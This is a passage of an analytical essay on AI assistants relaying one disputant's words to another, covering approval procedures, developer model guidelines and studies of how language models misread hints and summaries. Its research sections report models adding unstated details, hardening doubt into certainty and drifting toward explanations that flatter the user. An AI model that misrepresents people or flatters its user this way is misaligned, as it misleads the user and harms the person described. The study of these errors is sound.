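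The AI-assisted text here consisted of questions rather than summaries of anyone's position, but a question can also carry a damaging presupposition, such as "Why did you wait until March to report the fault?" Dana can remove the presupposition if given a chance to amend the question. One case cannot show whether the review helped to settle the highway dispute, since the parties also had a mediator, a shorter list of issues and each other's written answers.

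For mediation in general, the American Arbitration Association recommends that parties confirm, correct or supplement an AI-drafted outline of the issues. It also tells mediators to check everything a language model produces before using it, because models can leave out important details or invent plausible ones.

The association also runs an AI arbitrator for disputes that rest on documents alone. An arbitrator decides a case instead of helping the parties agree, so a party whose position the system gets wrong may lose money as a result. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains the review step by pointing out that parties often feel a judge or arbitrator hasn't properly understood their evidence or arguments. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* sets out how much the parties can change at each stage:

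| What the AI produces | What the parties can do |
|---|---|
| Summaries of their claims, exhibits and legal sources | Confirm or edit them |
| Summaries of the case, the positions and the key issues, with a timeline | Give feedback for the human arbitrator to consider |
| An analysis of the key issues | Nothing, because they don't see it |
| A draft of the award | Nothing, because they see only the final award |

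Parties can correct the AI's first summary of their claims, but after that they can only object, not veto. Denying them a veto makes sense for the award, since nobody should get to edit the decision in their own case, but less sense for the later summary of the parties' positions. If that summary again describes Dana's claim as a demand for a new boiler after Dana has changed it to a refund, Dana can only complain and hope the human arbitrator notices.

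In other systems, professionals do the checking. The Singapore International Mediation Centre's tool, MAIA, reads documents that the parties upload and tabulates where their positions agree and differ. In *AI and Mediation*, McLaughlin lists professional review of all MAIA's output before use as one of the tool's safeguards. Professionals can spot an invoice that MAIA made up. But if MAIA lists a new boiler among Dana's demands, a professional who has only Dana's three sentences can't know whether Dana wants one.

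A mediator could also let people criticize its draft without giving them a veto. The Habermas Machine, for example, revises its draft of a group's common statement after the members criticize it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Most people who ask an assistant about a dispute have no such procedure, so a lot depends on how the developer wants the assistant to behave. OpenAI describes the behavior it wants in its Model Spec, which it reorganized in October 2026 around five values, including honesty, human agency and care. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully live up to the document.

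OpenAI comes close to the approval view in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. It warns that a model which "privately decides" what someone really wants undermines human agency by substituting its own judgement. For example, if a user might later regret sending an angry email, the model can point this out and help the user think about it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will decide as a decision the user has already made.

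The assistant did that when it told Lee that Dana would move out. But OpenAI's warning is about the people who direct the model, and Dana isn't one of them if Lee asked for the summary.

The same is true of the new rules on context described in Cornelißen's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). The model should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred. Where something is unclear, sensitive or costly, it should state its assumption or ask. An agent that pays bills automatically, for instance, should check with the user if a payee's bank details have changed. The model should also avoid sharing private information where it doesn't belong, so if a user has mentioned her pregnancy, a draft message to her colleagues mustn't reveal it. A developer could easily extend these rules to people in Dana's position, but as written they cover only how the model treats its user.

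The Model Spec addresses people other than the user mainly under "care", which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes as attending to the circumstances of those affected and following social and professional norms. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), says this includes people who appear in the work. Dana appears in a summary of Dana's message, so care would extend to Dana. One could also argue that a model acting as a mediator should follow mediators' professional norms, including the rule on private sessions.

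Anthropic published a constitution for its model, Claude, in January 2026. Under it, Claude must not create a false impression, even through technically true statements, selective emphasis or misleading implicature. This would rule out a summary that tries to make Dana look petty by mentioning only the £150 Dana has spent. Under the constitution, Claude should also respect people's ability to reason and reach their own conclusions.

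Claude acts on instructions from Anthropic, businesses that build on it, and users. It should still treat other people with decency and care, and it shouldn't deceive or harm them on a user's behalf. Anthropic compares Claude's role to that of a mediator, among others, and wants it to be able to argue for positions it doesn't hold in terms that their supporters would recognize and endorse. This resembles Rogers's test, but it doesn't require asking an actual supporter.

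None of these rules covers relaying one person's words to another or requires the model to get that person's approval first. An assistant that mistakenly believed Dana wanted a new boiler could tell Lee so without intending to deceive anyone. The rules against deception protect Dana from an assistant that deliberately misleads Lee, but they offer less protection against an honest mistake.

### When approval means little

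A mediator who asks for approval may get a careless answer, because people often approve things they haven't read. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 people to sign up for a fictitious social network. Its terms of service contained trick clauses, including one that required users to hand over their first-born child as payment, and 98% of participants missed them. Dana would probably read three sentences about Dana's own boiler much more carefully, but by the fifteenth summary in a long dispute, Dana may be clicking "approve" without reading.

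People who read carefully can also accept a statement that misrepresents their view. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave 160 people a questionnaire about moral questions. They then used a concealed patch of glue to swap some of the statements for their opposites, leaving the participants' ratings unchanged. When asked to read out and explain their answers, 69% of participants accepted at least one of two reversed statements as their own view, and many argued for it.

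That experiment relied on a trick, and some participants may not have had firm opinions about the statements. Dana surely knows whether paying for repairs is annoying, but may not have decided what to ask for, and might adopt whatever a well-written draft proposes. If the assistant suggests "Dana would like a long-term solution to the heating", Dana may find that sensible and approve it. Lee then offers a repair contract at Dana's expense, and Dana realizes too late that the main concern was money.

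The way a mediator asks can also make it hard to say no, as Paul, the divorcing father, found. A mediator who wants an honest answer should ask what Dana wants before offering any wording. The draft should then show which parts came from Dana's message and which the mediator added, so Dana can concentrate on the additions. Dana should also be free to answer "I don't know yet", and the mediator can pass that on.

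Looping also takes time. If Dana and Lee each send five messages and have to approve every relay, they have ten more messages to read and answer. The assistant can reasonably skip approval when a relay adds nothing or the matter is urgent. If Dana writes that the boiler is leaking, the assistant should forward the message at once. It needs no approval because Dana wrote it for Lee to read.

### Approval and the written record

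It is harder to decide how much weight Dana's approval should carry. Dana is the best authority on what she or he wants now, but not on what Dana wrote last week, because people can reinterpret their own words to suit their goals, as Macagno and Capone pointed out.

Suppose Dana's message had included the sentence "I'll take the next repair out of the rent." Lee's letting agent asks the assistant for a summary of the correspondence, and Dana will approve only "Dana raised some concerns about costs." If the assistant sends this, the agent won't know that Dana said they would deduct the next repair from the rent, but if it adds that information, it passes on something Dana hasn't approved.

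The assistant can avoid the choice by separating the record from Dana's current position. It could write, "On 3 May Dana wrote, 'I'll take the next repair out of the rent.' Dana now says this was said in anger and won't happen." The second sentence needs Dana's approval, while the first only has to match the email. The agent may doubt Dana's explanation but will still know what Dana wrote.

This only works for things Dana has already told the other side. If Dana made the threat to a mediator in a private session, the mediator has to keep it secret unless Dana agrees to share it or the law requires disclosure.

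### When nobody can ask Dana

The view is least practical when the mediator can't reach the person it represents, which may be the most common case. Suppose Lee pastes Dana's message into an assistant and asks, "What does Dana want?" The assistant has no way to contact Dana, who may not know it exists. If it followed the approval rule strictly, it would have to refuse to answer, and Lee would have to guess, perhaps less carefully than the assistant would.

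A sensible fallback is for the assistant to quote Dana and add a labelled guess that mentions the main alternative. The label belongs in the same sentence as the guess, as in "I'm guessing that Dana wants a new boiler." If the assistant instead writes "Dana wants a new boiler" and adds a note at the end that it may have misunderstood, Lee can easily copy the sentence into an email and leave out the note.

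The assistant can also help Lee do what Rogers recommended, by drafting a reply to Dana:

> I understand that you've paid for two boiler repairs since March and that you're not happy with how things are. Have I got that right? What would you like me to do?

The draft doesn't mention a new boiler, so it neither gives Dana the idea nor suggests that Lee has agreed to buy one. Dana can now correct Lee directly, even though the assistant never contacts Dana.

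### The relay that Dana approves

An assistant that can reach Dana would begin by writing to Dana:

> I'd like to tell Lee that you've paid for two boiler repairs since March and that some of the neighbours have had their boilers replaced. Is there anything you want Lee to do? You ended with "I'm not sure I can go on like this." Should I quote that, explain it or leave it out?

Suppose Dana answers that Lee should refund the repairs, that the last line was about being worn out and not about moving, and that the neighbours don't matter. The assistant shows Dana a new draft, Dana accepts it, and Lee receives:

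> Dana has paid for two boiler repairs since March and asks you to refund them. Dana is worn out by the breakdowns but isn't planning to move out. Dana has read and approved this message.

Lee can now answer a definite request. Dana chose to leave the neighbours out of the message, which would have been risky for the assistant to do alone. If Dana asks for a new boiler next month, Lee can fairly treat that as a new demand.

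If Dana doesn't reply and Lee needs an answer, the assistant can still forward the original three sentences.

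## Are people committed to what they only imply?

Suppose Lee reads Dana's three sentences as a request for a new boiler and orders one. Dana correctly objects, "I never asked you for that," but Lee may still feel misled.

How much harm a mediator does by reporting Dana's hint as a demand depends partly on whether listeners hold people to their hints anyway. Psychologists and linguists have tested this by asking people to judge speakers whose hints turned out to be false or who didn't do what they had implied they would.

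### Hints that turn out to be false

In *Saying, presupposing and implicating*, Mazzarella, Reinecke and colleagues (2018) gave each of 291 people recruited online a short story set at work. In one story, the reader is a supervisor who asks two colleagues why the projector isn't set up. Adam answers that Louis removed it and that it is at the central office. Joe answers only, "Louis gave a presentation at the central office yesterday." It later turns out that somebody had mislaid the projector and that Louis had used a different one. The reader then decides which colleague to give a demeaning project and which to ask for advice about kindergartens.

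Of the 41 readers who compared a plain statement with a hint, 30 chose to trust the colleague who had hinted. Twenty-six punished the colleague who had made the plain statement, but a split of that size could easily be due to chance. When the researchers repeated the comparison with 50 new readers, 35 trusted the colleague who had hinted, and the vote on punishment was tied.

Readers did not show this leniency to speakers who presupposed the falsehood. Someone who says "It was Louis who removed the projector" takes for granted that somebody removed it, and readers trusted such speakers about as much as those who stated the same thing outright. The result held in two further experiments with 151 and 74 readers. So if Dana had written "Why did you take so long to send a plumber?", Dana would probably be held responsible for the claim that Lee was slow, just as if Dana had stated it.

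Readers might have forgiven Joe because they thought he hadn't meant to suggest anything. To rule this out, Mazzarella and colleagues asked readers whether the speaker had meant the hint, and counted only those who said yes. This excluded 130 of the 210 people who had read a hint. Readers answered after learning what had happened to the projector, which may have made Joe's remark look more innocent. Even so, a mediator who finds a hint obvious shouldn't assume that most readers would agree.

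The experiment also doesn't show how much trust Joe kept. Readers had to choose one of the two colleagues, so a slight preference for Joe counted as much as a strong one. Joe had also said something true, and some readers may have liked him for sticking to what he knew.

Hall and Mazzarella (2023) likewise found that people hold speakers less accountable for what they imply than for what they say. They discuss two explanations from earlier work. Hearers may share the responsibility for an implied meaning because they had to work it out themselves, or they may find it harder to tell how committed the speaker is to it.

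### Promises that somebody relies on

Bonalumi, Scott-Phillips and colleagues (2020) studied broken promises in *Commitment and communication* and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In one story, Jack tells Ben that he needs his €200 back or he won't be able to pay his rent on Monday. Ben replies, "Don't worry, I will definitely pay you back", and does so on Thursday. Ben kept his literal promise but paid too late for Jack's rent. Other participants read a version in which Ben promised to pay "before Monday".

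In a second study, the speaker only implied the promise. A student asks Jen to check her thesis, which is due in three days, and Jen answers, "I have some free time tomorrow." Jen returns it a day after the deadline. A third study used a video about watching someone's laptop and a comic strip about fetching umbrellas. Each time, participants rated on a six-point scale whether the speaker owed an apology, whether they would rely on the speaker in future, and whether the speaker had failed to live up to a promise.

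| Study | Participants | Did speakers owe an apology more if the promise was explicit? | Did people trust them less in future? | Did people more often think they had broken a promise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt and house plants | 255 | No | No | No, but only narrowly |
| Thesis and shared lunch | 294 | No | No | Yes |
| Laptop | 153 | No | No | No |
| Umbrellas | 157 | Yes | No | Yes |

People were therefore more reluctant to say that Jen had broken a *promise* if she had only implied it, but they were no more willing to rely on her again. Bonalumi and colleagues suggest that people may think of a promise as something put into words, even though they also hold speakers to what they imply.

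Whether the other person was counting on the speaker mattered more. In another version of Ben's story, he still promises to pay before Monday and pays on Thursday, but Jack's rent isn't due until Friday. Participants judged Ben less harshly, even though he had broken an explicit promise. The laptop video was an exception. Having two other people at the table made little difference, perhaps because neither had agreed to watch the laptop.

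The researchers' explanation is that speakers are answerable for whatever makes their words relevant to the listener. If you tell someone "It's 7.30" and you both know their train leaves at 7.32, you have to mean 7.30 exactly. If there is no train, a few minutes either way won't matter.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement may come from how each team measured people's reactions. Mazzarella and colleagues showed readers a plain statement and a hint side by side and made them choose, which brings out even a small difference. In the promise studies, each participant saw only one version, and the samples were large enough to detect a low-to-medium effect but could have missed a smaller one. People may blame a speaker slightly less for a hint even if their ratings don't show it.

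A promise is also about the speaker's own behaviour. Ben could have paid on time, whereas Joe may have made an honest mistake about the projector. Reliance can't fully explain the difference, because the supervisor was relying on Joe's answer too.

The hints also differed in strength. Jen could hardly have meant anything except that she would read the thesis the next day, but many readers doubted that Joe had meant anything about the projector. Mazzarella and colleagues give an example of a hint that would be very hard to deny. Mary asks her friend Susy whether her husband might be having an affair, and Susy answers that she saw him at the cinema with a woman. Susy knew the woman was his sister. She can say without contradiction that she never meant to suggest an affair, but Mary won't believe her.

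Whether a hint commits the speaker can depend as much on the setting as on the hint itself. In a case Bonalumi and colleagues mention, a lawyer asked Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He answered, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zürich." He had once had a personal account too, but the court cleared him of perjury because his answer was literally true. Bonalumi and colleagues regard courts and formal ceremonies as special cases in which institutions have decided that the exact words count. So Lee might reasonably hold Dana to a hint that a court would ignore.

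All these participants were judging characters in short invented stories and had no stake in the answer, whereas Lee might save money by insisting on one reading of Dana's message. The studies also tested false information and broken promises, but Dana was at most making a request. None of the studies included a mediator between the speaker and the listener.

### When people ask and when they hint

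If people hint to keep a way out, they should hint mainly when they need one. In *Rationales for Indirect Speech*, the psychologists Lee and Pinker (2010) tested this by asking 114 people to rate how likely a character was to use each of five wordings, from blunt to very indirect. In three stories, the character wanted to bribe a police officer, threaten a student or proposition a date. In the fourth, a new employee needed help with a statistical analysis.

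The researchers varied how awkward it was to ask for the help. The colleague was either another newcomer or the employee's supervisor, either an old roommate or nearly a stranger, and the job would take either a few minutes or more than three hours. These changes affected how politely people expected the employee to ask, but didn't make them expect a hint. People did expect hints in situations like the bribe, where the speaker couldn't be sure the other person would accept such a proposal.

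One of the very indirect wordings was "I'm probably going to miss the deadline because of this problem", which is a lot like Dana's last sentence. Asking a landlord for a boiler seems closer to asking a supervisor for help than to bribing the police, so one would expect Dana to ask politely but openly. Dana didn't, which is weak evidence that Dana either wasn't asking for a boiler or feared something worse than being a nuisance, such as losing the flat. In either case, a mediator has a reason not to report a demand.

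However, people's predictions about fictional characters are only a rough guide to what a tired tenant would write. Dana may not have thought about how to ask.

### When readers accept a distorted restatement

If Lee sees only the assistant's summary, Dana's reputation depends on whether Lee notices that something is wrong with it. Schumann, Zufferey and Oswald (2019), in *What makes a straw man acceptable?*, ran three experiments in French on readers' reactions to straw men. They found that a straw man was more acceptable in these cases:

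- It distorted a speaker's argument rather than the standpoint that the argument supported.
- It stood next to the rest of the reply without a connecting word such as *puisque* ("since"), which signals that the speaker is attributing a claim to someone else.
- It echoed what the other person had said explicitly rather than what they had implied.

By this measure, the most dangerous error in the assistant's first summary was probably the smallest one, "The neighbours have had their boilers replaced". It distorts one of Dana's reasons but keeps nearly all of Dana's words, so Lee has little cause to question it. If the assistant had instead inferred from a hint that "Dana thinks you look after your other tenants better", Lee would have been more likely to wonder whether Dana had said that.

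Readers don't accept every distortion. Younis (2026), in *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success*, compared arguments about giving to charity that restated an opponent's position accurately, distorted it, or left it out. Speakers who misrepresented their opponents seemed less trustworthy and less reasonable. Younis also describes an experiment by George Bizer and colleagues (2009) in which people chose between two candidates. A candidate gained support by attacking a straw man if the election was in a distant state, but not if it was in the participants' own state. People presumably paid more attention when the outcome affected them.

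Lee has good reason to pay attention too, but has only the summary. The readers in Younis's experiments and the French ones saw an exchange between two speakers, so they could compare the restatement with the original, which Lee can't do.

### What Dana has to answer for

Lee can hold Dana to what Dana said about the repairs and the neighbours, and to anything the message presupposes.

The last sentence is different because Dana wrote "I'm not sure". Mazzarella and colleagues also compared a colleague who was sure that Louis had taken the projector with one who thought so but wasn't sure. Of 37 readers, 31 trusted the unsure colleague more and 27 punished the confident one, so most readers made allowances for doubt when deciding whom to trust and whom to punish. When the assistant replaced "I'm not sure" with "will", it removed the doubt that Lee could have made allowances for. If Dana is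 still in the flat next summer, Lee may conclude that Dana was bluffing.

The hint about a new boiler doesn't commit Dana to much at first, because it could be a request for a refund and Lee hasn't yet acted on it. But suppose Lee writes back, "All right, I'll pay someone £60 to measure up for a new boiler", and Dana, who only wants a refund, doesn't reply. Lee would then have a fair complaint about the wasted £60. Bonalumi, Michael and Heintz (2021) argue in *Perceiving commitments* that people can see a commitment even where nobody has promised anything, if one person has led another to rely on them and both know it. On this account, the commitment comes mainly from Dana's silence. A mediator could prevent the problem by asking Dana about the boiler before Lee spends any money.

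These findings give some support to mediators who pass on only what was said, because a person who hints at something may lose less trust than one who says the same thing outright. A mediator who turns the hint into a statement takes away that advantage. Mediators who pass on what was meant can reply that the advantage largely disappears when the hint is clear and the other person is relying on it. If Lee had asked "Shall I order a new boiler on Friday?" and Dana had answered "Friday would be perfect", the mediator could safely report that Dana agreed.

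These findings don't justify a mediator attributing an unstated interest or an improved argument to Dana. The participants judged what speakers had conveyed, and Dana never conveyed that a new boiler would save Lee money.

If the mediator asks Dana to approve the wording, it doesn't have to guess how Lee would take a hint. But once Dana approves "Dana wants a new boiler", it is a plain statement, and Dana can no longer expect the leniency that people sometimes show towards a hint. The mediator should explain this before Dana agrees to the wording.

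## Do language models read too much into what people say?

If a language model infers more from Dana's message than an ordinary reader would, it may tell Lee about demands Dana never made, and if it infers less, it may miss Dana's request altogether. Researchers have found both errors, sometimes in the same model.

### Plausible details that nobody stated

In *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024) asked GPT-4 and a smaller model, Alpaca-13B, to summarize everyday conversations. Two linguists then marked everything in the summaries that the conversations didn't support.

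In one conversation, Greg tells Betsy he has to work late and asks if she can pick Johnny up. Betsy can't, and reminds him that Tuesdays are his days at the kindergarten. GPT-4's summary called Johnny "their son". Most readers would guess the same, but Johnny could be Greg's son from an earlier relationship. Ferracane and colleagues named this kind of error *circumstantial inference*, which means adding a detail that the conversation makes plausible but nobody stated.

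About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained something unsupported. Across the two language models, circumstantial inferences made up about 38% of the errors, compared with 1% for BART, an older and smaller model trained specifically to summarize. GPT-4 made fewer errors than BART overall, but its errors were harder to spot. A reader may notice a logical mistake, such as a wrong verb, because the summary stops making sense, but a circumstantial inference fits the rest of the story. More than half of BART's errors were logical mistakes.

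The researchers trace these errors to Grice's maxim of Quantity. Speakers leave out what they both know, so Greg has no reason to tell Betsy whose child Johnny is, and the model guesses what was left out. The researchers think this does little harm in small talk, but more if a model hears a doctor and patient discuss blood sugar and infers that the patient has diabetes. People in a dispute leave out shared knowledge too. If Dana mentioned "the usual arrangement" for repairs, an assistant might guess that Lee pays, when they actually split the bill. If the assistant presented that guess as Dana's position, Lee would think Dana was lying.

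It is hard to say whether the problem has shrunk since 2024, because later researchers counted different things. In *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) studied 192 summaries that Llama-3.3-70B wrote of chats between people and an AI assistant. They found at least one hallucination in 70% of the summaries, but they counted reporting remarks in the wrong order as a hallucination. One of their categories covers explanations that the summarizer makes up, such as saying that someone asked for a steak recipe "probably because they were hungry". These additions mostly came at the end of a summary.

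About a fifth of the summaries also stated a speaker's claim as fact. A mediator who writes "Dana has paid for two repairs" instead of "Dana reports paying for two repairs" does the same, and seems to take Dana's side if Lee disputes the bills.

*Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of assistants that answer questions about meetings, found that newer models do better. The researchers built a system that learns which questions cause failures and asks more of them. GPT-5.2-chat failed on 5.2% of the system's questions, GPT-4.1 on 10.1% and GPT-4.1-mini on 15.3%. These rates are higher than a typical user would see. In a separate comparison, 7.1% of the system's questions revealed failures, compared with 2.9% of randomly chosen questions.

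The most common failure, at 27%, was an overconfident paraphrase of ambiguous wording. Another 13% overstated a decision, and only 4% mischaracterized what somebody intended. These assistants were much more likely to turn "we might" into "we will" than to invent a motive. However, GPT-5.2 was also the grader, and it missed about one failure in five in a check on other meetings.

People also add things when they summarize. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026), human-written summaries scored between 77 and 85 for faithfulness, depending on the type of conversation, and did substantially worse overall than the best language models. A human mediator who summarized Dana's message from memory might be at least as likely as the assistant to add to it.

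### Readings that are too strong or too hostile

Summaries show what models add when they aren't asked to interpret. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) tested interpretation directly by keeping a question's wording fixed and changing the situation. For example, "Have you done your homework?" is a scolding when a stern father asks his daughter while she is playing a game, but when a panicked student asks her classmates, it is closer to a confession that she hasn't done hers.

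For each situation, a model had to choose among five possible implied comments. Each wrong answer would have fit the same question in a different situation, so the wording alone didn't reveal the right one. GPT-4o wrote most of the material. Arai and Ren kept only the 819 items on which at least four out of five people agreed, and used 400 of the more difficult ones to compare models.

People averaged 88% on those 400 items. The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 67%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 65%, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 64%, and GPT-5 scored 62%. The paper's introduction reports a narrower gap, with 89% for people and 76% for the best model. The researchers chose the items partly because models and people had disagreed about them, so models look worse here than they would in everyday conversation. GPT-4o scored 82% on the full set.

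When the models made mistakes, they tended to interpret remarks as unkind when people did not. In one item, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." It seems to have treated the sibling's confidence as contempt. People were reluctant to assume that a speaker meant to be unkind unless something in the situation showed it.

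In another item, a parent ignores a child's request for louder music, then asks the child, with a sheepish expression, to turn the volume down. People thought the parent just wanted less noise. A model interpreted the request as an apology for not considering the child's love of music. The sheepish expression is compatible with an apology but isn't enough to infer one.

A mediator could make both mistakes with Dana. It could read the remark about the neighbours as hostile ("You neglect your tenants") and read the last sentence too strongly, as a statement that Dana will move out. A mediator that passes on an insult the speaker didn't intend may start a second quarrel.

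Arai and Ren tested whether instructions could prevent this. They told models not to assume hostility without evidence, not to choose a reading merely because it was possible, and to reason through the situation step by step. Small models improved a great deal, with GPT-5-nano rising from 41% to 73% on the full set and GPT-5-mini from 71% to 81%. But the instructions made little or no difference to larger models, which developers would probably use for mediation.

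### Settling what the evidence leaves open

Every item in that test had an answer that most people accepted. Dana's last sentence has no such answer.

Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Did They Mean?*, wrote 24 questions about ambiguous situations in romance, teaching, work and friendship. In one, a supervisor has been unusually cold in two meetings, and the user asks, "Am I overthinking this?" The researchers put each question to GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash in March 2025. Of the 72 answers, nine kept the uncertainty and 63 settled something that the evidence left open, which the researchers call *interpretive closure*.

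Only 29 of the 63 answers gave a single account of what had happened or what the other person meant. The researchers reached 63 largely by also counting advice that made sense only on one reading. For example, when a user asked whether a friend had forgotten a debt or was avoiding it, Gemini leaned towards one explanation and recommended "a direct, but gentle, conversation". The researchers counted this as closure, although talking to Dana is what Lee should do. The first author did all the coding, without a formal check of whether another coder would agree, and the models are now old.

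The finding about hedging is more useful for mediators. In 63 cases, the answer used words such as "maybe" but still favoured one interpretation. Such hedges do little good. If an assistant tells Lee, "Dana may just be tired, but this does sound like someone who is getting ready to leave," Lee will probably start planning for a new tenant.

Models also built on users' suspicions more often when users described a situation as their own (13 of 36 answers) than when the same kind of situation involved somebody else (seven of 36). If Lee asks "Is my tenant threatening me?", the answer may partly reflect Lee's worry.

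*Reading Too Much Into It?* (Fong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines how models respond when a user keeps asking why someone behaved as they did. Its test, MentalLoom, contains 604 short invented episodes. In one, a friend offers the narrator a concert ticket, smiles briefly and goes back to his phone. Eight models first listed plausible explanations for the other person's behaviour. The user then asked three more times what explained it, sounding more troubled each time but adding no facts about the event. Another model graded how firmly each answer stated its explanations, and its grades largely matched the judgments of two psychologists who checked a sample.

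| How firmly the models put an explanation | First answer (a list) | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a possibility | 94% | 54% | 74% | 61% |
| As likely | 2% | 45% | 25% | 34% |
| With high certainty | 5% | 2% | 2% | 5% |

Almost all the first answers were tentative, which counts against the idea that models always jump to conclusions. Much of the later change probably comes from what the user asked for, because a list can treat every explanation equally, while an answer in "a few sentences" has to favour some of them. The answers also became less firm before becoming firmer again in the last one, when the user asked for clarity. But when Fong and colleagues asked the last question without the earlier conversation, the models gave less certain answers, so repeated questioning seems to have some effect of its own.

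Models differed widely in how much certainty they expressed. By the fourth answer, DeepSeek-V3.1 stated 18% of its explanations with high certainty, up from 2%, whereas Mistral-Small-24B still presented 95% of its own as possibilities.

The explanations also became kinder to the user. The share that reflected well on the narrator, or on how the other person felt about the narrator, rose from 18% to 37%. If Lee keeps asking about Dana's last sentence, an assistant could end up reassuring Lee that Dana is happy to stay, though there is no more evidence for that than for the ultimatum.

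When users began by describing symptoms of depression, the share of negative explanations in the first answer rose from 30% to 39%, although the event was the same. So an assistant's account of what Dana meant could depend on Lee's mood.

### Missing what people hint at

Other researchers have found that models infer too little. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) notes that many models fall back on literal readings, but it also reports that some leading models perform nearly as well as people on selected tests.

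The gap is larger in realistic conversation. *PILAPS* (Cao, Korhonen and Liu, 2026) tested eight models in English and Mandarin on purpose-written short stories and on longer dialogues from television comedies. Some items contained a remark that implies something by breaking one of Grice's maxims. In the English short stories, Gemini-3.5-Flash understood 98% of these remarks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 85% and Llama-3.3-70B 75%. In the longer dialogues, the scores fell to 87%, 65% and 47%, and the models' mistakes were literal readings more often than people's were. Comedy writers aim for surprise, so messages to a landlord may be easier to understand, but Dana's remark about the neighbours is the same sort of hint.

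Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026) tested people and language models on hints from recorded telephone conversations and other sources in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*. For example, one speaker says "We're close to the golf course", which suggests that the family plays golf there. On these natural hints, people scored 78% and the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 60%. The other leading models, including GPT-5.4, did worse than chance. Since the hinted claim was always the right answer, they must have rejected more than half of the hints. On short invented exchanges, GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched on scored 81%, compared with 91% for people.

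A mediator might sometimes prefer the models' caution, because many people live near a golf course and never play. A bigger worry is that models often failed to adjust when a speaker took back a hint. In the golf example, the speaker goes on to say, "Unfortunately the house is taking up time." People recognized the original hint and then found it less likely in 72% of the natural conversations, compared with 40% for the best model and 32% for GPT-5.4. The researchers estimated GPT-5.4's confidence from only ten sampled answers per question, so they may have missed small changes.

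A model that keeps the usual reading may tell Lee that Dana wants a new boiler even after Dana has withdrawn the hint. The models missed some outright denials, though they caught these more often than indirect ones.

### How one model can make both errors

In *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification*, Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues (2026) found that language models sometimes read too much into comments and sometimes read them too literally. They asked models to sort comments on eight controversial topics into arguments for, arguments against and non-arguments, then examined the mistakes of the three best models: GPT-5.2, gpt-oss-120b and a version of Llama 3.3 70B given further training based on DeepSeek R1.

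In about 2,030 cases, a model treated a pointed fact as neutral information. For instance, gpt-oss-120b identified no argument in a comment that students at schools without uniforms had higher self-perception scores. In about 1,146 cases, a model added context common in public debate but absent from the comment. In another 685, it attributed an intention that the words didn't support.

The topic affected which mistakes the models made. On the death penalty, 43% of the mistakes were neutral comments classified as opposition. On marijuana, the most common mistake was to classify a neutral comment as support. One such comment said only that cocaine has a medical use but that drug cartels control its production. The models seem to have assigned people the position that the models associated with the topic.

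Over-reading can even cause a model to miss a person's argument. One comment said that DNA cloning has helped to create plants with better nutritional value, which is a reason in favour of cloning. The DeepSeek-trained model classified the comment as no argument because it didn't address the cloning of humans or animals, a requirement the model had brought in from the familiar debate about cloning.

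This suggests that both errors can come from relying on what people *usually* mean. A model that does this will be right about typical speakers, but it will read too much into someone who says less than people usually do on the subject, and too little into someone whose hint depends on the particular conversation. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues found some support for this. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B correctly answered every question about whether "some" implied "not all", even after the researchers removed the sentence containing "some", which left the models with only general expectations to rely on. But none of these studies tested the whole explanation.

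Models also tend to make different kinds of mistakes. Pietroń and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b made about 1,222 of the 2,030 over-literal mistakes, while GPT-5.2 rarely made them but more often took neutral comments for arguments. Some of these apparent mistakes may be reasonable readings, but when the researchers re-examined 442 cases in which GPT-5.2 had disagreed with the original labels on abortion, they judged about 80% to be real errors.

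An assistant could make both errors in one summary of Dana's message. It might report what Dana said about the neighbours' boilers as news and the last sentence as a decision to leave. Lee would then get a threat without the request that might explain it.

Correcting one error can make the opposite one worse. If a developer tells a model to stick to the literal meaning, the model will miss more hints. Cao and colleagues tried the reverse, asking models to think about the speaker's state of mind before answering. Overly literal readings then made up a smaller share of the remaining mistakes, and other kinds, such as finding the wrong hidden meaning, made up a larger share. General step-by-step reasoning slightly increased the share of overly literal readings.

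### The missing test

None of these researchers gave a model one disputant's words to pass on to the other.

| Study | What the models had to do | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Ferracane and colleagues | Summarize everyday conversations | GPT-4, Alpaca-13B |
| Ramnath and colleagues | Summarize chats with an AI assistant | Llama-3.3-70B |
| Khairy and colleagues | Answer questions about meetings | GPT-5.2-chat, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini |
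| Arai and Ren | Choose what a question implies | o3, GPT-5 in three sizes, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3, Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Interpret ambiguous behaviour | GPT-4o, Claude Opus, Gemini Flash |
| Fong and colleagues | Interpret ambiguous behaviour four times over | DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-8B, Nemotron-3-Super, Mistral-Small-24B, Mistral-7B, Phi-4, Llama-3.3-70B |
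| Cao and colleagues | Choose what a speaker means | Gemini-3.5-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, three Qwen3 models, three Llama 3 models |
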